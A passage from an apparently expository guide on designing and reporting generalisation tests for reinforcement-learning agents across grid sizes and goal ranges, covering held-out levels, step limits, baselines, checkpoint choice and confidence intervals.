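Third, the test should change one quantity at a time. In E, every parameter is outside the training range in every episode, so a failure cannot be traced to any one of them.

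Agents trained at a single size also face an unusually hard test, because they have never seen size vary. Kirk and colleagues expect a policy to extrapolate better along a factor that varied in training, even when the test values are outside the training range. To check this, the researcher can add a group trained on a mix of 6×6, 8×8 and 12×12 grids, with the same total amount of training as the single-size agents.

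### Holding levels back at the training size

An agent's scores at its training size should come from levels it has not trained on. Otherwise, the drop in score on a larger grid reflects both the change in size and the unfamiliar layout. For procedurally generated levels, Kirk and colleagues distinguish between training on one level, on a small set, and on the full range except for some levels held out for testing. They think the third option should be standard practice throughout reinforcement learning.

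Small grids may have too few levels for this. A 5×5 DoorKey level has a 3×3 interior with a wall down the middle column. The agent and the key occupy two of the three squares on one side, which allows six arrangements. The agent can face four ways and the door can be in at most three rows, so there are at most 72 levels with the goal in its usual corner.

The same count gives at most 1,088 levels at 6×6, about 24,000 at 8×8 and about 800,000 at 12×12. An agent that trains on random 6×6 levels for long enough will see nearly all of them, so the researcher has to list the levels and exclude some from training. The 12×12 agents will also have trained on far more varied levels, which could explain an advantage that seems to come from size. Giving every group the same number of distinct levels, such as 500, removes part of this difference.

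*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests also testing the agent in unusual states at the training size. It distinguishes states that a trained agent normally visits, states it could reach but doesn't, and states that no sequence of actions can reach in the training environment. Every state of a 16×16 grid is unreachable for an agent in a 6×6 one. If the agent already fails in unusual but reachable 6×6 states, such as standing in a far corner after unlocking the door, its failure at 16×16 may have little to do with size.

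### Separating the changes in the Pac-Man test

The seventh and eighth stages of the Pac-Man experiments both had four ghosts, three extra lives and a limit of 512 actions. The seventh stage used 15×15 mazes with 118 pellets, while the eighth used larger mazes with 192 pellets and a different topology, meaning that the corridors connect differently. Wang and colleagues describe the result as the effect of a combined change.

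They also recorded how the games at the eighth stage ended:

| Version of the model | Cleared | Lost all lives | Ran out of actions | Average actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 270 updates | 0 | 92 | 4 | 261 |
| After 310 updates | 0 | 84 | 12 | 302 |

Most games ended because the model lost its last life, so the action limit was not the main cause of failure, but it might have become one if the model had survived longer. In one batch of training games at the seventh stage, the model took 363 actions on average to clear a maze from the beginning. At that pace, clearing 192 pellets would take about 590 actions, which is over the limit. Even at the pace of the fastest game in that batch, which took 299 actions, it would take about 486.

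Follow-up tests could separate the three changes. They would all use the same model and the same generous limit, for example 1,500 actions.

| Test | Maze size | Topology | Pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15×15 | Stage 7 | 118 |
| B | As in stage 8 | Stage 7 | 118 |
| C | 15×15 | Stage 8 | 118 |
| D | As in stage 8 | Stage 8 | 118 |
| E | As in stage 8 | Stage 8 | 192 |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of maze size, A with C the effect of topology, and D with E the effect of the number of pellets. The pellet comparison is possible only in the larger maze, because a 15×15 maze has 169 squares inside its outer wall, too few for 192 pellets. Also running E with the original limit of 512 would show how much the limit matters.

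These comparisons still don't completely isolate each change. Spreading 118 pellets over a larger maze makes the route longer, so the researcher should also record the length of an efficient route in each test. If the model clears no games in several of the tests, the share of pellets it collects can still show which change hurt its performance most.

### Environments that allow one change at a time

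DoorKey has a similar problem, because a larger grid also means a longer walk. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page describes a MiniGrid task with two settings, S for the size of each room and R for the number of rows of rooms. EnvPool's *Minigrid* page lists six versions, which add only rows from S3R1 to S3R3 and enlarge only the rooms from S3R3 to S6R3. Both changes still lengthen the route, but a researcher can compare the effect of adding rooms with that of enlarging them.

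A maze library with documentation hosted by the University of Stuttgart has separate settings for height, width, number of walls, size of the agent's view and step limit. But keeping a setting fixed as the maze grows can change the task. Sixty wall tiles fill 36 per cent of the interior of a 15×15 MiniGrid maze but only 2.5 per cent of a 51×51 one, which is almost an open room. Researchers have to decide whether to hold the number of walls or their density constant, or to test both.

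Testing each change alone can miss the effect of combining them. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) covers every combination of the designers' own changes to the Atari games Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, 72 versions in total. Space Invaders has five on-off changes, such as moving shields and invisible invaders, which give 2⁵ = 32 versions. For agents trained on the basic games, interactions explained much of the variation in zero-shot scores, meaning that the effect of one change depended on which others were present.

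A policy might handle a larger grid and more walls separately but fail when it meets both, so combinations are worth testing after the single changes. Two values each for grid size, wall density and number of objects give only eight combinations.

### Why returns from different sizes are not comparable

DoorKey's reward for success after t steps is 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. Neither the Farama Foundation nor EnvPool lists the limit for each size. In MiniGrid's source code, it is usually ten times the square of the grid's width, which is 640 steps at 8×8 and 2,560 at 16×16. It is worth checking the limit in the installed version before a test.

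The limit quadruples when the width doubles, but the length of the shortest solution only about doubles. A typical 8×8 level takes about 20 actions, and a similar 16×16 level takes about 40. The table compares a perfect agent with one that takes four times as long as necessary.

| Grid | Step limit | Shortest solution | Return, perfect agent | Return, four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 640 | 20 | 0.972 | 0.888 |
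| 16×16 | 2,560 | 40 | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| 16×16 | 640 | 40 | 0.944 | 0.775 |

With the usual step limits, an agent that is equally inefficient on both gr sizes earns a higher return on the larger grid. If the limit is 640 steps for both sizes, it earns a lower return on the larger grid. A change in return between sizes can therefore come entirely from the step limit.

An average return also combines speed with reliability. At 16×16 with the usual limit, an agent could average 0.90 by always succeeding in about 284 actions, or by taking the shortest route in 91 per cent of attempts and failing in the rest.

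Success rates avoid both problems. Packer and colleagues chose them for a similar reason. A heavier robot uses more energy, so it earns a different reward for the same walk, but walking 20 metres counts as success whatever the robot weighs.

### Setting the step limit

Success rates still depend on the step limit. The simplest way to handle this is to let every episode run to a generous limit and record the step at which the agent succeeds. The researcher can then use the same episodes to calculate how often the agent succeeded within two, five or twenty times the length of the shortest solution. Five times that length would be 100 steps in the 8×8 example and 200 in the 16×16 one.

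No single rule for setting the step limit suits every agent. Following the left-hand wall, as ACCEL's agents roughly did, can take over 4,000 actions in a 51×51 maze even when the goal is close. A strict limit would have counted many of their slow successes as failures. Measuring the success rate at several limits shows whether an agent is slow or unable to find the goal.

The step limit also affects training. An agent that hasn't yet learned DoorKey usually fails and uses all its steps, 360 at 6×6 and 1,440 at 12×12. If every group trains for the same number of episodes, the 12×12 agents may get up to four times as much experience. If every group gets the same number of steps, the 12×12 agents get fewer attempts. Matching the number of steps and then checking that each group's score has stopped improving solves most of this problem.

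### Can the test levels be solved at all?

A score of zero on a large grid is uninformative if the levels have no solution. DoorKey always puts the key on the agent's side of the door, but generators that place blocks at random can block every path to the goal. Researchers can find these unsolvable levels with a shortest-path solver and remove them.

For DoorKey, the solver can use breadth-first search over states that combine a square, a direction and one of three stages: no key yet, key in hand, or door open. States include direction because turning takes an action, and stage because the door opens only with the key. A 16×16 grid has at most 196 × 4 × 3 = 2,352 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. The search also finds the shortest solution, whose length can be used to set step limits.

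The solver sees the whole level, whereas the agent sees only 7×7 tiles and has to look for the key. Even an excellent agent will therefore take longer than the solver. A hand-written program that explores with the same limited view is a fairer standard for speed.

Random actions provide a lower baseline, which is the success rate expected by chance. This rate is usually higher on small grids, as in Pappalardo's DoorKey tests, so a trained agent whose score falls from 12 to 2 per cent between 5×5 and 16×16 grids may have been close to chance on both.

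### Failure to transfer or failure to learn?

KeyRoom, a task in the MiniHack library of grid worlds, shows why the target-trained baseline matters. As in DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. When Samvelyan and colleagues introduced MiniHack in 2021, their agents learned to solve KeyRoom at size 5, but agents trained at size 15 did not solve it at that size.

Suppose agents trained at size 5 score zero at size 15, and baseline agents trained at size 15 with the same algorithm also fail. The zero could equally be due to poor transfer or to size 15 being too hard for the algorithm, a possibility the researcher could miss without the baseline. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right until some agent learns the larger version, perhaps through a curriculum or a better method of exploration.

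| Held-out levels at the training size | Agents trained on the test size | What a low test score means |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | The agents failed to transfer |
| High score | Low score | The test size may be too hard for this algorithm |
| Low score | Any score | The agents did not learn the task well enough to test transfer |

A policy can exceed the baseline, as in the invented 16×16 results. Practice on easier tasks can make a hard task learnable, as it did for the robot model in the LIBERO-Long experiment.

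The baseline also needs the same tuning as the agents under test. Rusu and colleagues trained separate experts on the Atari variants for up to 200 million steps each, and searched for good training settings for each variant. They reported the three best agents from each search, which they acknowledge may inflate the scores. If only the baseline gets this treatment, part of the gap between it and the transferred agents comes from the extra tuning.

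### The same design for goal ranges

A goal-range test should also score targets outside the training range separately, because a wide range usually contains the narrow one. In the standard Fetch pushing task, the target lies within 0.15 metres of the gripper's starting position along each of two axes. If the test doubles this to 0.30 metres, a quarter of the targets still fall inside the training square. A policy that succeeded on all of those targets and no others would score 25 per cent.

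Testing in separate bands is better, for example with targets up to 0.15 metres away, 0.15 to 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.45, measured along the axis with the larger offset. Packer and colleagues did much the same by leaving the R range out of E. A separate group of agents can train on each band and then be tested on all of them, which gives a matrix like the one for grid sizes. Another group can train on all the bands together.

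The researcher can separate the effect of a new position from that of a longer push by setting the block's starting point as well as the target. Starting the block 0.10 metres from a target in the outer band tests a new position at a familiar distance.

The same controls apply to goal-range tests. A scripted controller can identify distant targets that are off the table or out of the arm's reach. A motionless arm replaces random actions as the control. In the standard pushing task, it scores about 7 per cent because the block sometimes starts within the 0.05-metre tolerance of its target. If the ranges for both the block and the target double, it scores about 2 per cent. Distant targets also take more steps to reach, so the standard limit of 50 steps may be too low.

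### Choosing the checkpoint before the test

Checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training, can perform very differently. The Pac-Man model cleared 77 of 96 games at the seventh stage after 270 updates, 27 after 305 and 61 after 310. With differences this large, the choice of checkpoint could affect the results more than the choice of training method.

Wang and colleagues used the same eight mazes to monitor training, choose checkpoints and report results. They therefore call their best score, 78 of 96, a validation result rather than an independent test.

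Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test sizes inflates the score even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50 per cent at 16×16, and each makes 100 attempts. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 56 per cent, and the highest of twenty about 59. If the checkpoints do differ, the choice also uses information from the test levels, so the test is no longer zero-shot.

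The same applies to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the length of the agent's memory. Packer and colleagues picked the values that performed best on the training version. In the DoorKey design, this means splitting the levels at each training size into three sets: one for training, one for choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters, and one for the reported score.

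This rule may not narrow the choice much on small grids, where dozens of checkpoints might score close to 100 per cent. The researcher can then decide in advance to use the last one, or choose by success on a separate size, such as 10×10, that is not in the matrix. If she uses a 10×10 grid, she should report it, because a larger grid would then have influenced which 6×6 and 8×8 agents were chosen.

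The matrix should use the checkpoint chosen beforehand. Scores for the other checkpoints are useful in a separate analysis, for example to see whether success at 16×16 rises early in training and then falls, as PPO's return did in the icy maze.

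## How should the results be reported?

Reducing the results to one average, or treating every episode as independent evidence, can make even a well-designed size test misleading. The main result should be the success rate at each test size, with an interval that reflects how much separately trained agents differ. Results from only a few trials are weak evidence. A robot policy that fails all four of its trials could still have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and it takes about 550 independent episodes per method to distinguish a success rate of 4 per cent from one of 8 per cent.

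### Four measures and when they mislead

| Measure | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often does the policy finish within the step limit? | The limit is too strict at some sizes |
| Path length divided by the shortest path | How direct is the route when the policy succeeds? | The policy succeeds only on easy levels |
| Return normalised by a target-trained baseline | How does the policy compare with one trained at the test size? | The baseline has barely learned the task |
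| Generalisation gap | How much lower is the score than in training? | The training score was already low |

Researchers usually average path length over successful episodes only, so the mix of levels in the average changes with grid size. Suppose an agent solves all 100 test levels at 8×8, and its routes average 1.4 times the shortest length. At 16×16 it solves only the 20 levels where the goal is visible from the start, and its routes average 1.1 times the shortest length. The agent would look more efficient at 16×16, even though it fails most levels there.

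One remedy is to compare routes only on levels that both policies solved. Another, common in navigation research, is success weighted by path length:

SPL = average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the shortest path length and p is the agent's path length. If every successful route in the example has the stated ratio, SPL is 0.71 at 8×8 and 0.18 at 16×16. SPL should still be reported alongside the success rate because, like an average return, it combines speed and reliability in one number.

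For normalised scores on Atari games, a random agent usually counts as 0 and an average human as 1, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain. In a size test, an agent trained at the test size can take the human's place:

normalised return = (transferred agent − random agent) / (target-trained agent − random agent)

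The random, baseline and transferred agents all play the same levels with the same step limit, so the normalised return avoids much of the distortion in comparing raw returns between sizes. But a poor policy can still have a high normalised return. If the random agent scores 0, the baseline 0.02 and the transferred agent 0.04, the normalised return is 2, although both trained agents nearly always fail.

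The generalisation gap is more informative when split into two parts. Suppose an agent solves 99 per cent of its training levels, 90 per cent of new levels of the same size and 60 per cent of larger ones. Of the 39-point gap between the training levels and the larger ones, 9 points come from unfamiliar layouts and 30 from the larger size and whatever changed with it.

### How an average hides a collapse

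The success rates below are invented. Both policies trained on 8×8 grids.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 | 12×12 | 16×16 | 24×24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| B | 100% | 99% | 97% | 50% | 4% | 70% |

Policies A and B have the same average success rate, but A is mediocre at every environment size, while B is excellent up to 12×12 and almost useless at 24×24. A curve of success rate against size shows this difference.

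The average also depends on which sizes the researcher included. Without the 24×24 grid, B leads by 86.5 per cent to 71. With an added 32×32 grid, where A scores 64 per cent and B scores zero, A leads by 69 per cent to 58. If route length varies a lot within each size, a second curve of success against shortest-path length is worth plotting, because the planning networks in an earlier section failed on long paths even when the maze size was unchanged.

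### Training runs, levels and episodes

Success rates vary for three reasons. The policy's actions or the environment are partly random, so the same policy can succeed in one episode and fail in the next on the same level. Some levels are harder than others. Training the same algorithm again also produces a different policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and lists causes of variation that include the initial weights, exploration, the order of the training data and small irregularities in how graphics processors calculate.

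Suppose R networks each play E episodes on the same L levels. Leaving aside the possibility that some networks suit some levels better than others, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

√( σ²_run / R + σ²_level / L + σ²_episode / (R × L × E) ),

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. The next table assumes an average of 50 per cent and standard deviations of 20 points between runs, 20 between levels and 41 between episodes.

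| Training runs | Levels | Episodes per level and run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 500 | 9.3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 9.2 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.0 points |

Ten times as many episodes make almost no difference, while four times as many training runs nearly halve the error.

A claim about an algorithm is a prediction about what will happen when someone trains it again, so the training run is the unit of evidence. *TRACED* tested ten networks per method on 100 mazes each, all 51×51. Its own method solved 27 per cent on average, and ACCEL solved 20 per cent. If all 1,000 episodes per method were independent, each average would be accurate to within 3 points, and the difference would look decisive. But if the published spreads of 23 and 25 points are standard deviations between networks,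 the 95 per cent intervals are about 11 to 43 per cent for *TRACED*'s method and 2 to 38 per cent for ACCEL, so the results are no evidence of a difference.

A claim about one particular trained policy, such as one a company plans to install in a robot, doesn't require multiple training runs. The sample then consists of the levels on which the policy is tested.

Large matrices also make false positives more likely. If a researcher compares two equally good methods in 15 independent cells and tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 54 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to 0.33 per cent.

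### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much results vary when algorithms are compared using only a few training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs. Published comparisons typically used 3 to 10 runs, but the median score across games remained substantially uncertain even with 50.

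One recommended summary is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight networks solve 90, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 per cent of large mazes. The ordinary mean is 13 per cent, mostly because of one network, and the interquartile mean is 2.5 per cent. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it hides the evidence that training occasionally works. With so few runs, a plot can show all eight scores.

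In a size test, the interquartile mean should be calculated across runs separately for each size. Pooling scores from different sizes can hide a collapse, because the interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Suppose five networks each score 98, 96, 90 and 0 per cent at four sizes. The five zeros make up the lowest quarter of the 20 pooled scores, so they are dropped and the interquartile mean is 93 per cent.

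To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw N runs at random from the N available, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

"Stratified" resampling draws N runs for each task from that task's own runs. This suits Atari, where each game has separately trained agents. In a size test, the same network produces the scores at every size, so a researcher who combines sizes should resample whole networks and keep each network's scores together.

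The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few runs. If all five networks score zero, every resample scores zero and the interval has no width. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were good with as few as ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They also caution that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs, as is the case at any one grid size. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but suggests checking whether the scores suit a method that needs less data, such as Student's t interval.

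### Zero successes in four trials

In the robot test where policies trained on four objects had to move only one, three methods each failed all four trials. With an exact two-sided 95 per cent interval, that result is compatible with any true success rate from 0 to 60 per cent. The upper limit is the success rate p at which a policy would fail four independent trials with probability 2.5 per cent, and solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.025 gives p = 0.60.

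The Wilson interval is a common alternative. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Published confidence intervals should be labelled by type, because different types give different ranges for the same result. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 4 trials is 0 to 49 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends either the Wilson or the exact interval for rates near 0 or 100 per cent, where the simplest approximation breaks down. Even with 20 successes in 20 trials, the exact interval's lower limit is 83.2 per cent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result in ten trials, including 0 to 28 per cent for no successes.

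Overlapping intervals do not prove that two policies perform alike. The fourth method in the robot test succeeded in all four trials, which gives an exact interval of 40 to 100 per cent. This overlaps with the interval of 0 to 60 per cent, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives a p-value of 0.03.

### Telling 4 per cent from 8 per cent

PLR and ACCEL solved 4 and 8 per cent of the 101×101 mazes. The standard formula for the number of independent episodes per method is

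n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.04 and 0.08, n is 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550.

The 51×51 test in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* had 500 episodes per method, slightly too few to tell averages of 4 and 8 per cent apart even if the episodes were independent. They came from only five networks per method. In *TRACED*, the networks' scores at 100×100 had a standard deviation of 14 points. If PLR's and ACCEL's scores varied as much, telling their averages apart would take about 190 training runs per method, however many mazes each network played. The two averages therefore show that both methods nearly always fail at 51×51, but not which is better.

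### Ninety-six games on eight layouts

The Pac-Man model played 12 games on each of eight layouts. Two games on the same layout are likely to end alike, so the second adds less information than a game on a new layout. If ρ is the correlation between results on the same layout and m is the number of games per layout, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent games |
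|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 1 | 8 |

For the model's 77 wins in 96 games, the Wilson interval is 71 to 87 per cent if the games are independent and about 60 to 92 per cent if ρ is 0.3. Playing one game on each of 96 layouts would avoid this dependence with the same amount of computation. It still wouldn't show how a second training run would turn out, and Wang and colleagues say that repeating training with different seeds would help strengthen their claims.

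### Recent advice from robotics

Robot trials are slow, so samples are often small, usually 10 to 60 trials according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Success*. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of 50 per cent, ten episodes leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way. It advises at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to 10 points. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, also arrives at about 100. For claims about unseen objects, he counts objects instead of trials. By the same reasoning, the sample size for a claim about larger mazes is the number of mazes.

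The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, ran 50 real and, with a few exceptions, 200 simulated trials per task, policy and condition. On the real robots, the team tested all the policies in random order on each starting arrangement before moving on to the next, and the evaluators did not know which policy was running. In simulation, giving every policy the same levels provides the same matching with no extra work. The team also states that its uncertainty estimates apply to individual checkpoints and do not include the randomness of training.

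Sequential tests can save trials. The one from Snyder and colleagues starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 set before the trial. The test declares the new policy better once the score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent, however often the researcher checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

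Results can also be graded, with partial credit for progress. Snyder and colleagues found that this distinguished between policies sooner than counting successes did. Huang and colleagues count the subtasks a robot completes in the right order before its first mistake. Using the raw count avoids a problem with percentages when tasks differ in length. A robot that always places two objects and then fails has completed 67 per cent of a three-object task but only 40 per cent of a five-object one, with no change in skill.

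Trials that follow one another without a reset are not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, recommends either treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between the jobs within it. It warns that the usual statistical correction for clustered data can be unreliable when there are few runs.

### What to publish

A reader needs the following to interpret a size or goal-range test:

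- The training and test ranges, in the same units. The PAIRED paper, for example, gives no separate size for its test mazes.
- What changed and what stayed fixed, including wall density, number of objects and shortest-path length.
- The observation format, including the size of the view, any padding, and how much of the past the policy can remember.
- The step limit at each size. In one task, the TRI LBM Team measured more success on real robots than in simulation. When the team cut the real trials off at the simulator's time limit, their success rate fell to a similarly low level.
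- The numbers of training runs, levels and episodes, stated separately, with the type of interval. Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that tested real robots, 19 never give the number of trials.
- The rule for choosing checkpoints and agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the best score during training instead of the final one could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms.
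- The full train-test matrix, with smaller and larger sizes, target-trained baselines and random actions.
- Types of failure, such as collisions, timeouts, loops and arrival at the wrong goal. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend describing failures alongside success rates. In one simulated task from the TRI LBM Team, the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials, a problem that the success rate of 33.5 per cent does not reveal.
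- The test levels themselves, or the generator and its seeds, with the result of every episode. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their Pac-Man study lacks complete information on how they divided the maps between training and testing. Agarwal and colleagues released the scores of all their individual runs, so that others can recalculate the intervals.
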